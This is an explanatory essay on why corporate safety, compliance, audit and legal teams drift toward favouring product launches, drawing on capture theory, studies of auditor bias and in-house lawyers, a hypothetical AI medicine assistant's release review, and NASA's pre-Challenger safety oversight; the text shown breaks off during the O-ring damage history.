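# When internal governance functions become advocates for faster deployment

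## What does it mean for a control function to become an advocate of speed?

Companies that sell risky products usually employ people to check their colleagues' decisions, such as risk officers, compliance lawyers, safety engineers, ethics reviewers and internal auditors. A unit with this job is called a control function. Its members sometimes come to push for the launches that the company hired them to question. Political scientists and economists have studied a similar change in public regulators since the 1950s, under the name "capture".

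Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that answers questions about medicines on 1 June, and the head of product wants to keep that date. The safety team has a written rule that the assistant can't be released while it recommends a dangerous dose in more than 1 of every 1,000 test questions. On 20 May the team runs the test and finds 4 in 1,000. The assistant has to pass a review, or gate, at which the head of the safety team can refuse to sign. The team has a veto if that refusal stops the launch, but only an advisory role if the head of product can ignore it. Either head can escalate the dispute by taking it to someone with more authority, such as the chief executive or the board.

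Auditors sort these people into three lines, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which last revised it in 2020. The first line is the business that takes the risk, here the product unit. The second line, here the safety team, supplies expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two. An auditor might ask whether the safety team ran its test and whether anyone has ever enforced the rule.

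The IIA strongly protects the third line's independence but gives the second line much less protection. Third-line auditors answer to the board, take no management decisions, and do not vouch for any activity they have recently run. The head of the second line may also report to the board, and the law requires some regulated financial firms to have a similar arrangement, but the IIA still counts second-line work as part of management and "never fully independent from management". Each company decides whether its second line can veto anything. The second line includes bank risk managers and AI safety teams with a say over releases.

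### From captured agencies to captured colleagues

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal agency that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reports that this letter inspired some of the founding scholars of capture theory, but cautions that it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission later did.

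It inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, among other scholars. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Bernstein described a life cycle in which regulatory agencies lose their vigour as they age. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its ...", so his explanation did not depend on agencies declining over time. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since Congress created the board in 1938.

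An investigator would look for different evidence under the two accounts. Under Bernstein's, the agency was once vigorous and its decline can be dated, but under Stigler's it may never have changed. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, criticized the older theory on this point, arguing that not every agency starts out virtuous, so there is often nothing to conquer. A company can similarly set up a safety team whose real task, from its first day, is to get launches through. That team's history will show no shift toward speed, and it has not been "captured", because the term applies only to a function that once did its job and then stopped.

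Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They argue that anyone who alleges it should offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. That person should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

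Much of this changes when regulator and regulated share an employer. The regulator's conduct is easier to judge, because a company's safety team often has a written rule, such as 1 in 1,000, and one can check whether the team kept to it, whereas "the public interest" is contested. The rule itself may still be a bad one. The direction of the pressure also differs, since a product unit wants its own release let through, while the airlines in Stigler's main cases wanted a regulator that kept rivals out.

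Intent is harder to require of an internal team's capture than of a public regulator's. Shared pay, deadlines and loyalties can move a safety team even if nobody plans it and the head of product never lobbies anyone, so a definition that required intent would miss a large share of the worrying cases. Sympathy for the business is also a weaker warning sign in an employee than in a public official. It is normal for a safety engineer to want her company to prosper, while an aviation regulator who wants a particular airline to prosper is already suspect.

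Inside a company, capture is a lasting shift in which a control function comes to serve the aims of the unit it oversees. It takes the form of advocacy for speed when the function argues for release, or eases its own standard to allow it, without new evidence that the release is safe.

### Six ways to reach the launch date

The medicines assistant can go out on 1 June by six routes, and from outside the company they may look much alike.

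| Outcome | What happens before 1 June | The team's standard or conclusion | The evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Engineers add a filter, a new test finds 0.6 dangerous answers in 1,000, and the team signs | Moves towards release | Improves |
| Overruled | The team refuses to sign and the chief executive releases the assistant anyway | Stays put | Unchanged |
| Bypassed | The head of product relabels the launch a "preview", which needs no review | Stays put | Unchanged |
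| Kept for show | The team files an objection that no decision-maker reads, and the press release praises the company's safety review | Stays put | Unchanged |
| Dissolved | The company disbands the team | No team is left to have one | Unchanged |
| Captured | The team raises its limit to 5 in 1,000, or argues that waiting would be overcautious, and does the same at later launches | Moves towards release | Unchanged |

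A safety team has been captured if its standard or conclusion moves towards release when the evidence of safety has not become stronger. Signing off on a product does not by itself show capture, and neither does a product's release over the team's objection, however bad the decision.

A single lapse is not capture, because capture has to last; Carpenter and Moss likewise require that regulation go astray "consistently or repeatedly". A team may also fairly change its rule when it learns something new about the danger, for example if it discovers that half the answers it counted as dangerous were harmless rounding errors. Being overruled can be hard to distinguish from capture. A team that the chief executive has overruled three times may sign the fourth launch because it expects to lose. Under the test, this changed conclusion counts as a step towards capture, even though the team's members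 may privately think what they thought before.

Engstrom (2013), in a Harvard law journal, argues that there is surprisingly little solid evidence of capture by material reward, and that capture by ideas, without any reward, starts to look like ordinary competition between ideas. If the head of product persuades the safety team over lunch, it is hard to say whether the team has been captured or convinced.

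This objection is a serious one for public agencies, since almost any policy can pass as serving the public. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that one must also know what the regulator would have done without the lobbying. Inside a company, the team's own earlier position helps answer that question. If the team held on 20 May that 4 in 1,000 was too many, and holds on 30 May that 4 in 1,000 is fine, it should explain what it learned in those ten days. This doesn't fully answer Engstrom's point, because a good argument can change a mind without any new data, but the team should then present that argument in a form that others can check. Where no record of the earlier position survives, this test can't be applied, and telling the two apart requires other evidence.

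Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new regulator, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common. A safety team that has let its limit rise to 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 will still stop an assistant that gives 50. Closing such a team because it has become too lenient could easily leave customers worse off.

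### Decoupling and "ethics suppression"

In three of the six outcomes (overruled, bypassed, kept for show), the team remains sound but has no effect. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the resulting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what its members do. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them to, and that daily work can carry on with little regard to those structures.

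Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, applies the idea to AI companies and draws a useful distinction. Ethics washing is outward-facing: a company adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible. Ethics suppression happens inside. The company may be perfectly sincere, the review exists and people staff it, yet it has little practical effect on what the company develops and releases. Frimpong lists five ways in which this comes about:

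- ethics staff can advise but cannot take a concern to anyone able to stop the work;
- shorter development cycles leave no time for real review;
- leaders rank speed above ethical concerns;
- responsibility is scattered across legal, policy, engineering and product units;
- the company gives its ethics work publicity but no authority.

The study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and its conclusions go further than its evidence supports. Frimpong used only public material (company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic work) and coded it by himself, without interviews or internal records. He acknowledges that he therefore did not observe any release decisions. He also picked companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies over governance. Such a sample can illustrate suppression, but it can't show how common suppression is or that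 competition causes it, since it includes no company under less competition for comparison. The Microsoft case is the weakest because Frimpong found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, yet still counts it as a sign that mature governance does not remove the risk.

The concept is still worth keeping, mostly for its contrast with capture. A suppressed team still objects, but nobody acts on its objections. A captured team may have plenty of influence because it no longer obstructs product managers, who invite it to meetings early and give weight to its approval. The remedies differ too. Frimpong recommends that regulators check whether reviewers can veto a deployment and escalate concerns. A veto would help the safety team that refused to sign on 20 May, but a team that has already talked itself into 5 in 1,000 would not use it.

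### The case for helping

A good control function does more than say no. Frimpong notes that companies under pressure come to see reviews as hindrances, and a team that only refuses gives product managers a reason to call their next launch a preview to avoid review. He recommends building review into development, where it can change a product before the deadline is close. The IIA takes a similar view of risk work in general. In its model, formerly called the Three Lines of Defense, all three lines should create value as well as protect it, and even for internal audit "independence does not imply isolation". According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), a guide from the auditors' institute in Britain, the new name drops "defence" because the word suggested controlling and avoiding risk.

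Scholars of public regulation have made the same case for closeness. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that scholars should stop name-calling and study when a close relationship serves or undermines the public interest. She treats this as an empirical question, which seems right for companies too. If the safety engineers spend the last week of May helping to build the dosage filter, the assistant may launch on time and be safer. They will have sped up the launch, but they still pass the test because the evidence improved. However, they will then have to judge a filter they helped build. The IIA forbids its auditors to do this but has no such ban for the second line.

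Delay also has costs that someone bears, and a review that ignores them is incomplete. Stigler cites an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. That figure comes from price regulation half a century ago, so it is weak evidence about safety reviews today.

The test depends partly on who would be harmed by a delay, and how. Suppose the head of product shows that people now get their dosing advice from web pages that are dangerously wrong 20 times in 1,000. An assistant that errs 4 times in 1,000 might then prevent injuries, and a safety team that changes its conclusion for this reason is responding to evidence about safety. Suppose instead that the head of product shows that a competitor will launch in June. That may be an excellent reason to hurry, and the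 chief executive is entitled to weigh it, but it isn't evidence about whether the assistant will harm anyone. If the safety team changes its conclusion because of the competitor, it has started doing the product unit's job, and the chief executive no longer gets an assessment from anyone that is based only on the risk.

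## Why do people hired to check decisions come to favour them?

A safety team may raise its limit on dangerous answers from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 without anyone having bribed or threatened it. Researchers who have studied auditors, company lawyers, compliance officers and bank risk managers suggest four ways this can happen. People who work on someone's behalf begin to see the facts as that person would like them to be. Staff whose colleagues doubt that they are needed try to win acceptance. Specialists gain influence by being useful to the managers they check. And people inside a company gradually restate outside rules as business aims. Psychologists have tested only the first of these in experiments. The evidence for the rest comes from interviews and fieldwork, which can show how such staff understand their jobs but rarely whether their decisions became worse.

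### Taking a side

A company pays outside auditors to certify that its accounts follow the accounting rules. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working for the company affects the auditor's judgement. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases on which the rules gave no clear answer. In one, a media company pays $200 million for a loss-making American football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, and books the full $212 million as goodwill, an intangible asset.

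The researchers told half of the auditors that they were working for the company and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100.

These auditors had reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The gap might be wider among less cautious auditors. However, the comparison group worked for an investor and may have become stricter than usual, so the experiment can't establish that the company's auditors became more lenient. When the auditors worked out their own figures for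 the disputed items, the difference between the two groups was too small to rule out chance.

The next experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of an invented company, each with an adviser, and everyone read the same information. The advisers first helped their own side, then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive, their estimates still favoured their own side. The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when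 they were $4.2 million below the professors' value.

The advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly with how they were paid. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped that their client would reward them with further business. A third experiment varied how well the advisers knew their clients, from never meeting them to chatting for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies, and this made no significant difference either. These two results deserve less weight than the main finding, because each experiment had only 56 advisers and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

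If having a side is enough to bias people, removing a safety team's launch bonus may achieve less than intended. Safety engineers who must judge a dosage filter they helped to build are in much the same position as the advisers. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers faced no lawsuit or loss of licence if they were wrong. Moore and colleagues also concede that some advisers may have kept to their figures in private to look consistent with what they had said in public.

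*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how a small bias can grow over several years, which an hour-long experiment can't show. It calls this process moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on last year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they have done. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalization of deviance, among the engineers and managers responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets. Separately, she pointed out that NASA's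 safety staff depended on the people they were supposed to check.

Fear of punishment does not necessarily stop auditors from coming to favour the decisions they check. An auditor who objects will certainly disappoint people she works with every day, and may lose income at once. If she stays silent, she may never be found out, or it could take years. People tend to risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain loss now.

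Moral seduction is a theory assembled from earlier psychological research, without new data on whether real auditors go through these four stages. The 2006 article argued that people approve somebody else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. This would matter a great deal for reviewers, who mostly say yes or no to other people's plans, but the later experiment with professional auditors did not support it. Half of the auditors had to work out their own answer before they saw the company's, and this made no significant difference to how often they approved.

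The theory also predicts that there will often be no incriminating memo, because nobody intended anything corrupt. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, looked for such evidence at hearings in 2000, and the accounting industry pointed out that there was none. The prediction is plausible but makes the theory hard to refute, since an honest auditor would not have written an incriminating memo either. The theory also doesn't explain everything that went wrong at Andersen. The firm's internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group, made recommendations about the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought Andersen down. Senior people at Andersen overruled the group, so its members seem to have kept their judgement.

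### Winning acceptance

Auditors can point to a legal duty when a client complains. Ethics and compliance officers, whose job is to see that employees behave ethically and obey the law, often have a weaker position. In *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) studied what these officers do, building their theory from interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. Most of the officers had their jobs because outsiders doubted the company, but they found that their own colleagues questioned whether they belonged there.

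*Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 40 officers. One of the researchers, den Nieuwenboer, thought that officers struggled for legitimacy partly because their success is invisible. When they do their job well, there is no scandal, so it is hard to ask for money to continue the work. Some officers therefore reported what they could count, such as the number of employees they had trained or the number of calls to the ethics hotline. These figures are ambiguous, because a rise in calls might mean that employees trust the hotline or that more of them have something to report. Some officers also avoided the word "ethics", which they called the "e-word", and talked about integrity or business principles instead.

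This could lead officers to approve more launches. Colleagues can see the effect of a delayed launch in the sales figures at once, but they have no figures for the scandals an officer prevented. By their measures, she will look more valuable if she helps with launches than if she stops them. In *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues add that colleagues see these officers as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return, which gives them another reason to be agreeable. Still, the interviews are evidence of a motive and don't show that officers approve more launches. An officer who says "integrity" instead of "ethics" may still refuse exactly what she refused before.

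Nelson and Nielsen (2000), in *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, came closer to the decisions themselves. In the mid-1990s they analysed interviews with 42 lawyers employed by 22 large American corporations, and sorted them by how they approached their work:

- "Cops" (17 per cent) gave only legal advice, and were willing to refuse a request and take the matter over a manager's head.
- "Counsel" (50 per cent) mainly gave legal advice but mixed in some business and ethical judgement.
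- "Entrepreneurs" (33 per cent) advised on business decisions and promoted the legal department's services to managers in business terms.

Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they marketed the law to their colleagues in this way, and 13 said doing so affected the advice they gave. They worried that managers would otherwise see the legal department as expendable. Managers could also take a question to a more lenient lawyer, or go ahead without asking a lawyer. One lawyer said that in his company "it's a no-no to say no".

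The admission by those 13 lawyers is some of the most direct evidence that seeking standing changes what control staff tell the business. But a lawyer who makes advice more palatable may have changed the conclusion or only the tone, and the figure does not separate the two. The proportions are also rough, because Nelson and Nielsen found many of their lawyers through referrals, the sample was unusually senior, and they counted anyone who did not clearly fit another type as "counsel". They suspected that entrepreneurs had become more common since the 1960s and 1970s, but they inferred this by comparing their interviews with older studies and had no measurements over time.

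They also looked more closely at one large financial company, which they called Alphacorp. Managers there knew which lawyers were strict and could often choose whom to work with. One manager wanted a subsidiary that could behave more aggressively than its wholesome parent company, and he compared it to a "John Gotti Collection Agency", after the New York mafia boss. Lawyers had earlier advised that this was impossible. He took the problem to a lawyer he described as "empowering", who found a way to do it.

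Legal advice can become more permissive without any lawyer changing their mind, because managers take their questions to permissive lawyers, who then rise. Nelson and Nielsen expected the cops to adapt or fall behind. A team can also become more permissive when strict staff resign. Interviews with the remaining lawyers might find that all of them had been consistent throughout their careers.

### Being useful

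Control staff still need contact with the business, because a risk manager whom nobody consults can't prevent much. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They recorded how the managers made personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools for them. The researchers called this second activity "toolmaking".

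In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compared two banks' risk groups, which had the same influence on paper. They reported that the group at the bank they called Saxon did critical work throughout the organisation, while the group at Anglo had little visibility outside its own specialities. They traced the difference to four skills: finding new uses for one's expertise ("trailblazing"), toolmaking, teamwork, and "translation" of specialist knowledge for other people. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's only in some.

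The Saxon group's position could become a weakness if its influence depended on managers still wanting its help. Suppose a risk manager builds a tool for comparing loans. Lending managers like it and invite her to their meetings, where she learns about deals while they can still be changed. Then the tool flags deals that the managers want to make. If she keeps the tool strict, they may return to their old spreadsheet and stop inviting her. If she relaxes it, they keep inviting her, and she tells herself that a slightly lenient tool is better than one nobody uses. She may be right. This sequence is inferred from how such influence works, and the comparison of two banks does not show how often it happens.

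There is better evidence that closeness can strengthen control. An executive at Alphacorp thought his company ought to tell another firm that it was also negotiating with a rival, but the president of his subsidiary refused. The executive went to a company lawyer, who worked the point into a memo, and the company eventually told the other firm, although the law did not strictly require it. The lawyer succeeded because he was already involved in the work and knew how to raise the matter without causing a confrontation.

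Formal authority probably helps too. Globe Law and Business, a legal publisher, quotes a study of trading by executives and other insiders in their own company's shares. The study concluded that a general counsel, the head of a company's legal department, can effectively limit how much insiders profit from private information "when given the authority". Working alongside the executives did not stop these lawyers from limiting their trades.

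Placing checkers closer to the business involves a trade-off. Lawyers inside business units told Nelson and Nielsen that they heard about questionable plans earlier and could stop them sooner, while one lawyer in a central department complained of having to "chase and spy on" executives to find out what they were doing. But the lawyers inside the units came under more pressure to agree with the people around them. Banks face the same trade-off with what they call a "1.5 line", which sits between the business and the independent risk staff of the second line. *Risk.net*'s *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence* reported that some banks thought this arrangement responded faster to risk and that supervisors were divided about it.

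### Turning rules into business aims

Staff can also keep a rule while gradually changing what they think it is for. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called one form of this the "managerialization of law". Many laws don't specify what a company must do to comply, so personnel managers, lawyers and compliance staff work out the details, usually in the language of good management.

In 1993 Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande published a study based on interviews with people who handled discrimination complaints inside organisations. The handlers tended to treat discrimination claims as ordinary management problems and to focus on restoring smooth working relations. The researchers saw a benefit in this, because it can extend the law to parts of working life that courts would never reach. But an employee's legal right may also become just one consideration among several.

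In the medicines assistant example, the safety team first sets its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 to protect patients. Someone then writes a policy document that managers will read, and explains in it that the limit protects customers' trust in the brand. A year later, surveys find that this trust is high. The limit now looks stricter than its stated purpose requires, and a proposal to raise it to 5 in 1,000 seems reasonable. The risk to patients has not changed, but people no longer discuss it.

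Nelson and Nielsen's lawyers had already taken a step in this direction by speaking of "legal risk". One of them said that lawyers assessed risks and businesspeople decided which ones to accept, though he would take a decision to a manager's boss if he thought the risk inappropriate. Half of the lawyers acknowledged that businesspeople usually had the final word on whether to run a legal risk. Even the researchers' model "cop", a chemical company lawyer, said that he could not forbid anything and could only warn people that they might go to prison. This accurately describes what most company lawyers can do, but it also makes it easier to treat a prohibition as a risk that enough profit can justify.

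This process can be hard to tell from ordinary learning, even for the person going through it. One employment lawyer at Alphacorp, who had previously worked for a public interest organisation, said that her values had changed somewhat over the years, as people's do when they get older, and that she would have left if she had not been comfortable with the company's. She also insisted that she still had the autonomy to put things right when the company had wronged an employee. The interview does not show whether the company or experience had changed her.

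Interviews support Edelman's idea, but they are weak evidence of how much of a rule's effect is lost in practice when it is translated for the business. The original rule might have had no effect if nobody in the business understood it.

### From police officer to business partner

Over several decades, control staff turned these pressures into a professional ideal. In the early 1960s, Donnell studied company lawyers at three manufacturing firms in the American Midwest and found them moving between the roles of "policeman" and "advisor". About twenty years later, Robert Rosen studied six manufacturers and argued that such lawyers should mix legal and business advice and become "decision consultants". In 1989 Rosen described a striking rise in their status. The Practice's *The In-House Counsel Movement* (2016) retells his account, in which the earlier "house counsel" was something like a house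 pet and the general counsel who replaced him had a pivotal role in the company.

Cost-cutting in the 1980s and 1990s put more pressure on legal departments to pursue this ideal, because they had to justify their budgets. Nelson and Nielsen heard lawyers talk about being "value-added" and becoming "players". After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on corporate accounts. Globe Law and Business notes that the Act emphasised the lawyer's role as a gatekeeper and made it harder for a general counsel to take an active part in creating value. The ambition survived, however. *The Inside Counsel Revolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, presents the mission of a great corporation as combining high performance with high integrity and sound risk management.

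Bank risk managers went through a similar change. New international banking rules, known as Basel II, expanded their duties in the 2000s, and the trade press discussed their strategic ambitions. Mikes (2008) asked in the subtitle of *Risk Management at Crunch Time* whether chief risk officers were "compliance champions or business partners". Ethics staff took up the phrase too. The Chartered Management Institute's *Ethics watchdog urges firms to change behaviour from within* (2014) included advice that part of the ethics function should act as a "friendly but critical business partner". Emily Miner, a director at Ethisphere, which sells compliance services, contrasts business partners with the mere "police" of corporate conduct. Ethisphere advises compliance staff to "lead with partnership, not policy".

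Under the 2014 advice, the ethics function is a critical partner that should still challenge senior people, whereas someone could follow the later slogan, which calls for a partner who puts policy second, without ever challenging them. Both are guidance on how to behave and don't show how compliance officers actually behave.

The saying that brakes let you drive faster expresses the same ideal. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the comparison in 1942 to argue that some restrictions on competition could help an economy to grow, and people in risk management have since adopted it. Kaplan and Mikes (2016) argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management adds value because it allows a company to take on riskier projects and strategies.

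A company that can detect a fault early and withdraw a product may reasonably launch sooner than one that can't. But if a driver with better brakes uses all of the improvement to go faster, neither the driver nor pedestrians are any safer than before. Comparing a safety team to brakes also leaves open who decides when to brake. Once a company values its safety team for the launches the team makes possible, a team that stops a launch appears to be failing at its job and has to justify itself.

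### An illustration: when is it worth saying no?

Simple arithmetic can show how a reviewer might approve too much without being careless. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A reviewer blocks a launch if the chance of harm multiplied by the loss from that harm is greater than the cost of blocking:

*p × L > c*

She therefore blocks whenever *p*, the chance of harm, is above *c/L*. Suppose *c*, the loss from blocking, is always 1. If *L* is only the damage to her own career, valued at 4, she blocks when *p* is above 25 per cent. If *L* is the company's whole loss of 50, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and if it is the public's loss of 500, to 0.2 per cent.

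| Chance of harm | Counting her own loss (4) | Counting the company's loss (50) | Counting the public's loss (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 10% | Approves | Blocks | Blocks |
| 1% | Approves | Approves | Blocks |
| 0.1% | Approves | Approves | Approves |

Launches with a chance of harm between 2 and 25 per cent are bad for the company, but a reviewer who protects only herself lets them through. Shareholders and the chief executive have good reason to want this fixed. Launches with a chance between 0.2 and 2 per cent are worth it for the company but bad for the public. Making reviewers more loyal to the company can't prevent these, because even a perfectly loyal reviewer would approve them. Somebody has to make the company take the public's loss into account, for instance through regulation or liability.

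The example assumes that blocking causes everyone the same loss, which is seldom true. If the company lost 25 from a delay instead of 1, its threshold would be 25/50, or 50 per cent, and the reviewer who blocks at 25 per cent would be more cautious than her employer wants. Managers who ask for "business partners" often believe they are in this situation, and sometimes they are right.

Sharing the blame makes the reviewer more permissive. If four people have to sign and each would bear a quarter of the blame, the reviewer's own loss from harm falls from 4 to 1, and her threshold for refusing rises from 25 per cent to 100 per cent. She would not block even a launch certain to do harm, because she would lose no more from the harm than from refusing. Her three colleagues can reason in the same way, so four signatures protect less well than one. The loss from refusing usually isn't shared, since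 everyone knows who held up the launch. If all four refused together and split that loss, each would bear 0.25, and the threshold would return to 25 per cent.

Moore and colleagues point out in their 2006 article that the US Congress replaced "joint and several" liability in securities fraud cases with proportionate liability in 1995. Under the old rule, one defendant might have to pay for the whole loss, whereas under the new one each pays for its own share. Accounting firms had supported the change, which left them with considerably less to lose.

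The mechanisms affect different parts of the formula. A reviewer who has taken the product unit's side may sincerely see a 30 per cent chance of harm as 15 per cent, and approve. Refusing is worse for a reviewer who needs acceptance or would lose her seat at the managers' meetings; if *c* doubles to 2, her threshold rises to 50 per cent. Where staff have restated a public duty as a business aim, the company's 50 replaces the public's 500. Heavier penalties raise the reviewer's own loss and may lower her threshold, but they do little if she has honestly misjudged the risk. In that case, it may help more to change whom she works for, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

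## How did safety oversight weaken at NASA and Boeing?

At NASA in the 1980s, many of the people who checked the space shuttle worked for the managers whose hardware they checked. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard, after a joint in one of its two booster rockets failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

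### Why nobody called the safety staff

The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency, and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most of the safety offices at the launch site, the Kennedy Space Center, reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. Marshall's safety and quality staff also shrank while the number of flights rose, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need less checking.

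The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned NASA that cold weather might stop the joints from sealing. Thirty-four people discussed the warning by telephone, but nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one either. The safety staff neither approved the launch nor raised an objection that anyone could have overruled.

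In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that NASA's internal safety units were weak because their money and authority came from the organisation they were checking. They lost people and skills when it cut spending, and they couldn't run their own tests. They also relied on the shuttle's engineers for information, and generally heard about a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

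NASA also had an outside panel, which Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was more independent than the internal staff but visited only occasionally. In 1974 its members wrote that they preferred to review programme management broadly rather than safety alone. The commission found no sign that they had ever studied the booster joint. Another panel, which looked for hazards to shuttle crews, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had effectively disbanded by 1980, before the shuttle first flew.

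One decision by a safety official looks more like capture. Until 1983, Marshall had to report problems with its flight-critical hardware to the overall shuttle programme managers at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, then submitted a change that ended the reporting of flight safety problems and trends, and the programme manager's office approved it. In May 1986 Raines said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was "operational". NASA had begun to call the shuttle operational after only four test flights.

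Raines's decision meets part of the test for capture. A control function eased its own requirement, the change lasted, and four flights were weak evidence that the shuttle needed less scrutiny. But Raines relaxed a reporting rule, which is different from arguing for a launch. The only explanation comes from a memo he wrote after the accident, and the commissioners, who had the memo, still found his decision difficult to understand. The commission produced no evidence that he wanted to speed up flights or that the booster managers had asked him for the change. He may have thought the paperwork was useless.

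### The O-ring record

Thiokol built each booster in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each of these "field joints", and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. Similar rings sealed the joint between the nozzle and the rest of the booster. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

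NASA and its contractor Thiokol had an early warning that the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets were poorly designed. In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which loosened the O-rings' seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos that were sent under his superior's name in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the commission that investigated the Challenger accident found no reply to the second. Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and it and Marshall had still not settled the matter by Challenger's final flight in 1986.

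In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once pressure had built up inside the booster. It changed the joint's rating from "1R", for parts whose failure could kill the crew but which have a backup, to "1", for parts with no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

After most flights, engineers recovered the boosters from the sea and inspected them. These are the main steps in what they found and how NASA and Thiokol responded:

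| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into the first ring of a field joint | Nobody reported it at headquarters' review for the next flight |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of the first ring in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and NASA accepted the risk |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable" |
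| STS 51-B, April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second eroded by 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each later flight |
| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and a nozzle ring eroded | Nobody mentioned it at headquarters' review for the next flight |

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Each time, the engineers treated the damage as a sign of increased risk, analysed it, and then redefined it as normal and acceptable. This raised the limit for acceptable damage, so damage on the next flight could exceed it only slightly. Several flights in between came back with no damage, which made the damage on the others look like isolated events with local causes.

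The engineers had evidence for their limits, so they weren't simply lowering a standard for convenience. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it still held against a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Since they expected erosion of at most 0.090 inches, they had a margin of about 5 per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, gave the commission a much higher figure. He divided 0.125 inches, which a ring had survived in a later test, by 0.053 inches, the worst damage yet seen in a field joint, and reported a safety factor of about two and a half. His arithmetic was roughly right, but he used the worst damage so far, while the 5 per cent margin was based on the worst damage that engineers thought possible.

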